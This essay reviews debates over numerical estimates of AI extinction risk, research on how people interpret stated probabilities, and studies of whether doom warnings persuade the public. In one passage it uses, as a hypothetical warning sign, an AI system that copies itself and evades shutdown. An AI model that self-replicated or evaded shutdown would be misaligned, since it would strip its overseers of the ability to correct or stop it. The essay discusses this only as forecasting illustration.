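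Narayanan and Kapoor's point about penalties is less convincing. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They argue that someone with only a vague range in mind should therefore report the higher end of it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. She gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 3.7%, rather than the middle value, 1%. If her beliefs were sound, about 37 out of a thousand unrelated events that she judged this way would happen, so 3.7% is accurate even if 1% is closer to what she would call her best guess.

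Some biases lower the estimates. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and they may avoid information that would make them feel doomed. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they don't discuss why, because they place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict freedom. That rule may be fair in political argument, but we can't use it to judge whether the estimates are too high or too low.

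### What Narayanan and Kapoor accept

Their criticism is narrower than their essay's title might suggest. They want policymakers to know that these particular probabilities do not come from a validated method, but they don't expect safety advocates to stop using probabilities. In the 2026 preface they write that forecasters do not intend to mislead, and that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, which he considers extremely valuable.

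Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, since a forecaster can build a relevant record on those, but choosing milestones that matter is difficult. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, based on forecasts from more than 1,300 people. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought was a poor guide to AI's effects on the world. They would rather see forecasts of changes in the labour market or in military spending on AI.

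### Probabilities for one-off events

Cosmos Institute makes a more basic objection, based on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which can be calculated, and uncertainty, which cannot. It argues that a doom estimate presents uncertainty as risk. The estimate also cannot be proved wrong, because if all goes well, someone who said 30% can point to the other 70%.

A single dry day doesn't refute a 30% chance of rain either. A weather forecaster's probabilities can be tested only over many forecasts, so the objection has to be that doom estimates don't belong to any such series, which is again the reference class problem.

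Scott Alexander, a blogger who puts the chance of AI destroying humanity this century at 20%, defends probabilities for unique events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He mainly argues that the alternative is vaguer language. Engineers might call a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely", but a space agency would plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance. He also rejects the claim that people know nothing about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, which is a reason to start with a low estimate, but AI seems more dangerous than a trivial invention, which is a reason to raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that such probabilities are legitimate in principle, but disagree with him about whether the estimate for AI is good enough for governments to act on.

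Alexander also argues that a probability isn't meant to show how much the speaker knows. The chance of heads is 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for one biased in an unknown direction. Listeners can ask the speaker how much evidence the number is based on.

The two coins differ in how much new evidence should change the estimate. If each comes up heads ten times in a row, the estimate for the fair coin should stay at 50%. For the coin of unknown bias, someone who began by treating every degree of bias as equally likely should now say 11/12, or about 92%. A doom estimate is more like the second coin's 50%, since a few striking events could change it greatly. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend work by Friedman and Zeckhauser that explains why two equal probabilities can call for different policies if one has better evidence behind it or if reasonable people disagree less about it.

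Listeners may not know to ask about the evidence behind an estimate. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, notes that most of the probabilities people hear from experts, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure. A client whose financial adviser gave her portfolio a 0.05% chance of going bust would be angry to learn that he had guessed, even if he sincerely believed the number.

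Defenders of doom estimates also argue that people who give numbers can be held to changing their minds. Suppose a worrier puts the chance of extinction at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. They then consider a possible warning sign, such as an AI system that copies itself and evades shutdown by 2030. The worrier gives the sign an 80% chance. She would raise her estimate to 12% if it appeared and cut it to 2% if it didn't, for a weighted average of 10%. The sceptic gives the sign a 1% chance, and would go up to 5% if it appeared and down to about 0.05% if it didn't. Whether or not the sign appears, one of them will have to change her estimate a lot. If they had only said "worrying" and "unlikely", both could claim afterwards that they had been right.

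This partly answers the complaint that no observation could count against a doom estimate. But in the 2023 study of worriers and sceptics, even one of the best warning signs was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

Cosmos Institute would prefer researchers to concentrate on claims that evidence could disprove, such as the claim that a particular training method makes a model deceptive. Those claims are much easier to test, but the institute concedes that they don't by themselves show how much to spend on AI safety rather than on preparing for pandemics.

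### Low numbers need evidence too

If the evidence can't support an estimate of 10%, it probably can't support one of 0.01% either. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could be so unsure about the size of the risk and still assert that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend that claim in a later essay, but their argument that forecasts are unreliable doesn't support it.

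Some critics dismiss all the estimates but still prefer the low ones. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless" (quoted in The Irish Times, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030*, 2026), but she also thought the superforecasters were probably closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if any estimates deserve some trust, the superforecasters' do, because trained forecasters have done better than subject experts in past research. But that research covers questions on which forecasters can build a track record, and they deny that such a record carries over to extinction.

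The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade someone will develop technology we can't be confident humanity would survive, the risk is credible enough to deserve urgent research and protective measures. Anyone who rejects this because they think the risk is too small must be confident that the chance is below 1%, which is also a probability judgment.

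This argument has to allow that people can be confident about some things they can't calculate. titotal gives the example of Vladimir Putin dying next year by slipping on a banana peel. Nobody can work out the probability, but everyone knows that it is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of an alien landing is similar, since nobody has seen any aliens on their way. AI is different because several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and many people who study AI put the danger well above 1%. Their estimates may be poor, but they make it hard to be as confident about AI as about the banana peel.

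### Averages and distributions

A person who is very unsure about a risk might give a range of probabilities instead of one. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, shows how much a single number can leave out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had broken an AI catastrophe down into six steps that must all occur. For example, people must have strong incentives to build powerful AI, safe AI must be much harder to build than unsafe AI, and the AI must gain enough power to disempower humanity. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each step was if the earlier ones had occurred. Multiplying the six average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe if someone builds such an AI.

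Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more. A single low answer is enough to produce a low result. If four steps have a probability of 60% each and the fifth has 10%, the product is about 1%, and the sixth step can't raise it even at 100%.

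From these results, Bates gives 1.6%, their geometric mean, as the best estimate of the risk, but stresses that the spread matters more than any single figure. Bates is right about the spread, but the probability of catastrophe that these answers imply is their ordinary mean, not their geometric mean. Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the risk of catastrophe is 1% if it is easy and 39% if it is hard. If 200 planets were in this position, about 100 would have the easy problem and one of them would be lost, and about 100 would have the hard problem and 39 would be lost. That is 40 out of 200, or 20%, which is the ordinary mean of 1% and 39%. Their geometric mean is about 6%, and anyone who used it to set betting odds would lose money.

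The 20% figure still describes the situation poorly, because the risk isn't 20% in either case. A government that heard only "20%" might take the same precautions whichever problem it had. If it knew about both possibilities, it would have a strong reason to pay for research into which one was true, since the answer would move the estimate to 1% or 39%. Bates draws the same lesson and adds that if we learn we are not in one of the low-risk cases, the danger is much greater than the average.

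The simulation probably misstates the spread because it mixes different people's answers as if the steps were unrelated. Someone who expects AI to be hard to make safe will often also expect it to be hard to contain. titotal recalls that in 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.

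Even an accurate probability can leave out what a decision-maker most needs to know. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Breaking a doom estimate into steps at least shows where people disagree. In Bates's survey, the 14 people who considered themselves full or marginal experts differed greatly from the full group of 42 respondents on only one step, the chance that a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity. The experts' average was 76%, compared with 57% for the full group, and that step accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates.

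## How listeners interpret a stated probability

Someone who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has to decide whether 10% is a lot. That decision depends partly on the wording, what the listener compares the number with, and who said it.

### Percentages and frequencies

In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists how likely mental patients were to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of a professional association, and 409 replied.

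Clinicians read another expert's assessment of a patient, Mr Jones. Among those who read that an estimated 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with only 21% of those who read that similar patients had an estimated 20% chance of doing so. Clinicians also judged him more dangerous when the risk was written as "10 out of 100" than as "10%".

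The later paper *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2003) explains this by the images people form. In follow-up studies, percentages made people think of one man who would probably hurt nobody, while frequencies produced images such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone". People told that 20 out of 100 patients are violent can picture those 20 and easily forget the other 80.

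Denominator neglect is the tendency to focus on the number of cases and give too little weight to the total they are drawn from. In one experiment, people could win $1 by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to a bowl with 1 in 10, although they knew the odds were worse. In another, people judged a disease that kills 1,286 out of every 10,000 people more dangerous than one that kills 24.14% of the population, although the second kills almost twice as many.

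In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) tested more formats on about 1,800 British adults. People imagined learning their chance of dying if they caught the disease, and rated it on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. For risks between 1% and 20%, the average rating was about 10 points higher when the same risk was written as "x in 100" rather than as a percentage, 13 points higher for "x in 1000" and 30 points higher for "1 in x".

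Some people who read "5%" may simply have set the slider 5% of the way along. To check this, Freeman and colleagues gave another group an 11-point scale. That group's ratings differed from the slider group's only for the 20% risk, but people might also match the percentage to a position on an 11-point scale.

Denominator neglect can't fully explain these results. Someone who pictured only the victims should find "50 in 1000" worse than "1 in 20", but people rated "1 in 20" as the higher risk. Whatever the cause, a journalist who changes "a 10% chance" to "a 1 in 10 chance" may make the risk sound considerably worse without changing the probability.

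The effect reverses when people produce the number themselves. Freeman and colleagues also described five people and asked participants to estimate each person's chance of dying. Estimates were highest when given as percentages, lower when given out of 100, and lowest when given out of 1,000. Slovic's clinicians also gave lower estimates on frequency scales. This reversal is consistent with the original effect, because people who find a risk more alarming as a frequency need a smaller frequency to express the same level of concern.

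The public's estimate of extinction risk moved in the same direction but by far more, falling from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question changed. The reversal also means that if a reporter turns a researcher's survey answer from a percentage into "1 in 10", readers may think the researcher is more worried than she is.

Extinction is harder to express as a frequency than violence or disease. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write material for patients, objects to the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't identify the group. Its preferred version is that 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes every year. Someone who says "10 in 100" about extinction would have to imagine a hundred worlds like ours.

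### Who is affected

Less numerate people, who have more trouble understanding and using numbers, may be more sensitive to the format of a probability. Peters describes an experiment in *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk* in which people read one of two statements about Mr Jones that differed only by a percent sign. Highly numerate people saw the same risk in either version, while less numerate people saw a lower risk in the one with the percent sign. In a jelly-bean test, 33% of less numerate people chose a bowl with 9 winning beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10, compared with 5% of highly numerate people.

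The evidence about Mr Jones is limited, since the statistics Peters gives imply only 46 participants. Freeman and colleagues found no sign that numeracy changed the effect of format among roughly 185 people who saw numbers without context. Education does not reliably prevent mistakes. Peters cites a study in which 16% of highly educated people gave wrong answers to questions such as whether 1%, 5% or 10% is the largest risk.

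Adding context helped more. When Freeman and colleagues described the age and health of the person facing the risk, the average difference between percentages and frequencies was no longer significant.

### What "unlikely" means

A speaker can avoid numbers by calling extinction "unlikely", but then each listener has to guess the probability. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, tried to solve this by giving such words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

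Readers don't closely follow the IPCC's definitions of its probability terms. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found that they interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews this research and adds that the meanings people gave to different terms overlapped a great deal, and that some people put the terms in the wrong order.

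Official bodies also define the same probability terms differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for EFSA and 60–90% for NATO. In the guidelines for US intelligence agencies, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. An analyst who followed those guidelines and put the chance of human extinction at 10% would have to call extinction "very unlikely", which most people would probably find far too reassuring.

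Giving numbers with probability words helps people interpret the words as intended, provided the numbers are where people will read them. EFSA reports that giving readers the IPCC's conversion table made their interpretations only slightly more accurate. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested several ways of presenting the intelligence guidelines on 924 people. When the range appeared in brackets straight after the word, people's interpretations matched the guidelines 66% of the time, compared with 32% when they had no guidelines. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up helped much less.

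Adding a number to a verbal probability may help most when the risk is small. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* reports that people gave higher estimates of the chance of a side effect when they read only words than when they read words and numbers, and that the gap was larger at low probabilities. A company spokesman who calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" to avoid alarming people may therefore leave them with a higher estimate than if he had said "1%".

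Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a numerical range with each probability term and to let authors narrow it when the evidence allowed, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". Verma, Howgego and Padma quote an IPCC author who saw no need for this, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and raised no serious objection. But people who give a word different meanings may not notice that they disagree, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that the policymakers understood the terms.

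### Whether a range costs trust

A scientist might leave out a range for fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust her less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People read figures such as unemployment statistics. Some versions gave a numerical range, and others said only that the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when they read the verbal caveat.

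These results are encouraging for speakers who want to give a range, but they may not apply to doom estimates. Statisticians measure unemployment by a known method, and the ranges are narrow. A listener who hears that the chance of extinction is "10%, but it could be 1% or 40%" might reasonably conclude that the speaker doesn't know.

In another experiment, Freeman and colleagues showed people mock-up results that included a range. People trusted a 20% risk of death (range 11–23%) slightly less than a 0.1% risk (range 0.01–0.3%). The wider range may have reduced their trust, or they may have been reluctant to believe bad news. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because the size of the risk and the width of the range changed together.

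*Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* cites research in which less numerate people trusted a statement about risk more when it contained no number, while more numerate people trusted it more when it did. A speaker addressing the general public will have both kinds of listener.

### How 15% can sound optimistic

In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of about 15% and described herself as an optimist. Listeners who compare that with the risk of a plane crash will find it horrifying, while those used to hearing 50% or 90% may find it reassuring, although it is higher than the median answer in surveys of AI researchers.

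People often can't tell whether a number is large until they see another one. In a study that Peters describes, people rated the attractiveness of a gamble from 0 to 20. One group saw a 7-in-36 chance of winning $9 and rated it 9.4 on average. Another group saw the same gamble with a 5-cent loss if they didn't win, and rated it 14.9 on average, even though it is a worse gamble. This is probably because $9 seems neither good nor bad by itself, but looks very good beside a loss of 5 cents. Only highly numerate people showed this effect, so being good with numbers doesn't always help.

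Listeners' existing beliefs can matter more than the stated probability. In one experiment, Freeman and colleagues described an 85-year-old man with two health conditions as having a 0.1% chance of dying, and a healthy 30-year-old man as having a 20% chance. Participants rated the older man's risk as higher, although the younger man's stated risk was 200 times as large. If people respond to AI in the same way, someone who thinks of it as a chatbot that gets recipes wrong may be unconcerned by a 15% estimate of doom, while someone who already fears it may be alarmed by 1%.

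Khan may also have been thinking of the 85% chance that AI doesn't destroy us. Peters and her colleagues asked people to rate students from their exam scores, and people gave higher ratings to a student with 74% of answers correct than to one with 26% incorrect. The difference was larger among less numerate people. An 85% chance of survival might similarly sound better than a 15% chance of destruction.

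A listener can understand a 15% doom estimate correctly and still call it optimistic or terrifying, depending on which other estimates they have heard. A test for probability neglect about AI should therefore also control people's exposure to other estimates.

### A percentage from a scientist

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, raises a concern like Valentine's about Hubinger's "more than 10%". Gold, a software engineer who builds AI infrastructure, thinks most non-technical people, including journalists, hear a percentage from an alignment scientist at Anthropic and assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence, when he believes it is neither expert nor based on evidence. He wants laboratory staff to warn the public and explain how things could go wrong without giving a number.

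Gold offers no evidence about what listeners assume, and the research on trust fits his claim only partly. If numbers mainly impressed people unused to them, less numerate people should trust a risk statement more when it includes a number, but they seem to trust it less. However, someone can distrust a number and still believe a scientist calculated it. The finding also may not apply to non-technical people in general, since many of them are numerate.

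A direct test would be fairly simple. Experimenters could tell people that an alignment scientist, a novelist or a survey of researchers had put the chance of extinction at 10%, then ask how they thought the number was produced. If people often said the scientist had calculated it from data, Gold would be right. The experimenters could also add "this is my personal judgment" to some versions and see whether that corrected the mistake.

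Without a number, people could not mistake the estimate for a measurement, but they would have to guess what "a serious risk of extinction" meant. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' judgments may be the best evidence available but also recommends other ways of describing uncertainty.

### Rewriting "10%"

Suppose an interviewer asks an AI scientist for her p(doom), and she answers "10%". She could have said this instead:

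> "If companies build AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of work within five years, I think there is about a 10% chance, or 1 in 10, that it will kill everyone by the end of 2036. That is my judgment from seeing how today's models behave in tests, and nobody can calculate it from past cases. A few more years of research could easily move me to 2% or 30%. I put the chance of a nuclear war killing everyone by 2036 at well under 1%."

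The scientist and her numbers are imaginary. Experiments support some of her additions better than others.

| Addition | Her wording | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | "kill everyone" | Mainly argument |
| Date | "by the end of 2036" | Recommended in guidance on medical risks |
| Condition | "If companies build AI that..." | Mainly argument |
| Basis | "my own judgment" | Mainly argument |
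| Second format | "or 1 in 10" | Experiments show that format changes how serious a risk seems |
| Range | "2% or 30%" | Experiments on official statistics found little loss of trust |
| Comparison | Nuclear war | Mixed results from experiments |

The case for stating the outcome, condition and basis of an estimate is still strong. "Doom" can mean many things, including some outcomes worse than death, according to *Varieties of Doom*. If a speaker gives a conditional estimate of 10% without stating the condition, listeners may take it for her overall estimate, which could be much lower.

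She gives both "10%" and "1 in 10" because neither format is neutral. Freeman and colleagues recommend using mainly percentages, which people found easier to understand, and adding a frequency for balance. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* summarises similar advice for expert witnesses, who should describe a defendant's risk of violence in several formats so that jurors don't overestimate it.

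The comparison with nuclear war is the hardest part to get right. People in Freeman and colleagues' research found it less helpful to compare a disease with unrelated harms than to see how it threatened different kinds of people. That favours comparing AI with another possible cause of extinction rather than with car accidents. But one comparison may not be enough, as Kunreuther and colleagues found with chemical plants, and the figure for nuclear war is also the scientist's own guess.

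The longer answer could also be harder to absorb. Peters describes a study in which people chose better hospitals when they saw only the most relevant information than when they also saw less relevant details. Journalists are also likely to shorten the answer. If they can add only a little to "10%", they should probably add the outcome and the date, because otherwise the audience doesn't know what has a 10% chance of happening.

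## Whether warnings of catastrophe persuade people and move them to act

Someone who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may raise her own estimate of the danger, start to worry, support stricter laws, or call her representative. None of these reactions guarantees the others. She could believe the estimate and feel nothing, or worry so much that she avoids the subject. Most studies of warnings measure only one or two of these reactions, so a warning found effective in one study may have changed only what people say they believe.

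Few researchers have tested warnings about AI. Many more have tested frightening messages about disease, accidents and the climate.

### Fear appeals

A fear appeal is a message that stresses a danger to persuade people to do something about it, such as give up smoking or get a vaccine. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each study, one group received a more frightening message than the other, and the researchers compared the groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

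On average, the more frightening message moved people towards its recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who got the more frightening message has about a 58% chance of being more persuaded than a randomly chosen person from the other group. If fear made no difference, the chance would be 50%. Results varied greatly between studies, and many were negative, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals generally backfired.

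Fear rose far more than persuasion did. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they were, the more frightening message raised fear by one standard deviation. The averages for fear and persuasion come from different sets of studies, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis on road safety, discusses one explanation, that emotions mostly affect what people think about and don't directly cause any particular act. Knowing that people are afraid is not enough to predict whether they will "sell their stocks, listen to the weather report, or start running".

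Making a frightening message more frightening seems to add little. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the highest level of fear with the middle one in 21 samples where researchers had used at least three levels. The difference was −0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24, so either a useful benefit or a real loss remains possible. Still, the best guess is that someone who has already alarmed an audience about AI gains nothing by describing the deaths in more detail.

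On average across all the studies, fear appeals worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will protect them. In a 1966 experiment by Chu, the effect of fear on behaviour was 0.36 standard deviations with a low-efficacy message, 0.52 with a medium one and 1.71 with a high one, in groups of about 240 people. But when Wurtele and Maddux tested messages about exercise on groups of 40, fear had its largest effect on the group that read no efficacy statement. Some theorists had predicted that fear appeals without efficacy statements would do harm, but the average across the studies did not support this.

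A bare doom estimate contains no efficacy statement, and a convincing one is hard to write. A breast cancer campaign can advise a woman to book a scan, which she can do by herself and which may save her life. She has no comparable way to protect herself from superintelligence. She can sign a petition or write to a politician, but she knows that one signature is unlikely to change anything. Signing a petition does have the advantage of being a single act, since fear appeals were more effective when they recommended doing something once rather than making a lasting change of habit.

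Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that messages worked better when they stressed the audience's own risk as well as the severity of the outcome. Such messages can stress a person's risk without changing the probability, so this finding does not necessarily count against probability neglect. In one of their examples, a message states that one in fourteen women will develop breast cancer. The stronger version adds "You also run that risk!", which makes the danger feel personal but leaves the chance at 1 in 14.

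Other researchers argue that fear appeals make people defensive and succeed only in rare cases, a decades-old dispute that *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* summarises. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as success. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, with larger effects on attitudes. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

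One null result on tetanus is weak evidence, and Tannenbaum's team reported consistent results when they analysed attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately. However, some of their behavioural studies relied on self-reports. Dolores Albarracín, one of the team, advised against relying on fear alone. According to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she expected that training people in the skills they need to change would be more effective in most contexts.

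### Doom and gloom about the climate

Climate change resembles AI risk more than breast cancer does, because no individual can prevent it and the worst consequences lie in the future. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from a literary text. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a fact about diet and emissions on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a dull task, searching for certain combinations of digits. The researchers paid to plant a tree for every page completed.

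One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message, meant to arouse negative emotions by describing the consequences of climate change. It raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other 10. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. It also reduced support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.

Fatigue may partly explain the result for trees, because the treatments that reduced planting also took the longest, and participants may have had less patience left for the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some treatments still reduced planting, while five others seemed to increase it. They also suggest that a vivid account of the damage may make planting a tree seem futile. If so, the efficacy problem is the same as with AI, since people come away feeling that nothing they do will matter.

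The finding about sceptics is less certain than the overall averages because the researchers hadn't asked people what they believed before the treatment and had to estimate it with a statistical model. Across the whole sample, no treatment reduced support for policy, and the most effective one, writing a letter to a child of the next generation, raised it by only 2.6 points. There was little room for improvement, as average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100.

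The doom and gloom message increased sharing even among people who mostly did not believe in climate change. Sharing takes a few seconds, and people may share something because it is shocking. If they treat AI warnings the same way, a doom estimate could spread widely even if few people believed it, and share counts would be a poor measure of how many people wanted new laws.

Giving people numbers about themselves doesn't necessarily lead them to act either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports another large comparison of methods, one of which was giving people feedback about their own carbon footprints. Major environmental agencies promote this method, but it failed to change behaviour.

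### Arguments about AI, with and without replies

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, has also studied how the public reacts to arguments about AI risk. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a second estimate.

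In the first poll, counterarguments appeared below each argument. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them, although many of those who lowered them said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and in the main poll 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

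An increase of 1.3 points is small and may not be real. Of 500 people, about 100 raised their estimates and about 75 lowered them. If the arguments had no effect and people were equally likely to drift either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place. The drop in the first poll is less likely to be chance, since a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen only about 1% of the time. But the versions with and without counterarguments ran in different polls, which may have differed in other ways too.

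AI Impacts called the polls "small and scrappy", and one result suggests that people's ratings should not be taken literally. One of the eleven arguments, included as a control, claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates of doom but was rated third most compelling, and some people may have meant that it was a good argument about music.

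The argument from expert opinion, which mentioned that experts put substantial credence, such as 5%, on human extinction, did worst. A reader of the post explained this by anchoring. Participants had already given their own estimates, with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%, so 5% was lower than most of their estimates, and they may have moved towards it. If everyone who read the argument had moved a tenth of the way from their first estimate to 5%, the mean would have fallen by 1.9 points, more than the average rise of 1.3 points. The reader also suspected that the first estimates exceeded what people really believed, because the world would look quite different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

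Moving towards 5% may be reasonable. A woman who guessed 11% and then learns that people who study AI say 5% has a good reason to lower her estimate if she trusts them. An experimenter could separate this from anchoring by telling some people that the 5% came from experts and others that a computer had picked it at random. If both groups moved equally, anchoring would be the better explanation. The argument may also have done badly by chance, because only about 45 people read each one.

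Whichever explanation is right, warning people by citing a survey's median estimate can reassure them. AI Impacts noticed that public advocates often cite expert opinion to justify their concern. Citing it would alarm someone who had assumed the risk was zero, but the typical participant in these polls did not start from that assumption.

### An evening at Harvard

The views of a live audience shifted more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions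 for another 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%.

The median makes the change in attendees' estimates look larger than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%", so a few people crossing the boundary could raise it by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range.

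Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of these newcomers gave a higher estimate after the talk, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers' initial estimates were similar to everyone else's, so the talk probably did affect them, but Kestin and Soares had no control group. They acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may feel some pressure to report one, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they weren't convinced.

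The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they arrived with a median estimate ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question without the condition about unimpeded development. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, so he had an interest in the result, although he and Kestin reported the two experts whose estimates fell. Nobody checked what the attendees believed a month later or whether they had taken any action.

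Counterarguments lowered estimates in AI Impacts' first poll, but estimates rose at Harvard despite them. This may be because Soares could answer Kestin's objections, while the people in the poll read objections without any reply. The reader who suggested the anchoring explanation also proposed adding a response to each counterargument in future polls, which would test this better than comparing an internet poll with an audience in a Harvard lecture hall.

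### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Campaigners care more about whether people act on a warning than whether they agree with it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they say they think talking about extinction is a poor way to do it. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

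Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

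This method forces people to choose, so it shows clearly which messages they prefer, but not whether any of them would cause people to act. If a message about jobs persuaded 4% of readers to write to their representative and one about extinction persuaded 3%, a campaign could use both. If the figures were 0.04% and 0.03%, neither message would be much use. The ranking could be the same in both cases, and the study had no control group that would distinguish them.

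The threat to jobs was the most compelling of the four messages, but the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe suggest that it may not move people to political action. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Because each theme had three messages, one weak message could lower that theme's average. A line about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real lowered the mental health average considerably. Different wording might also have raised the average for extinction, though the researchers found that the theme generally mattered more than the wording.

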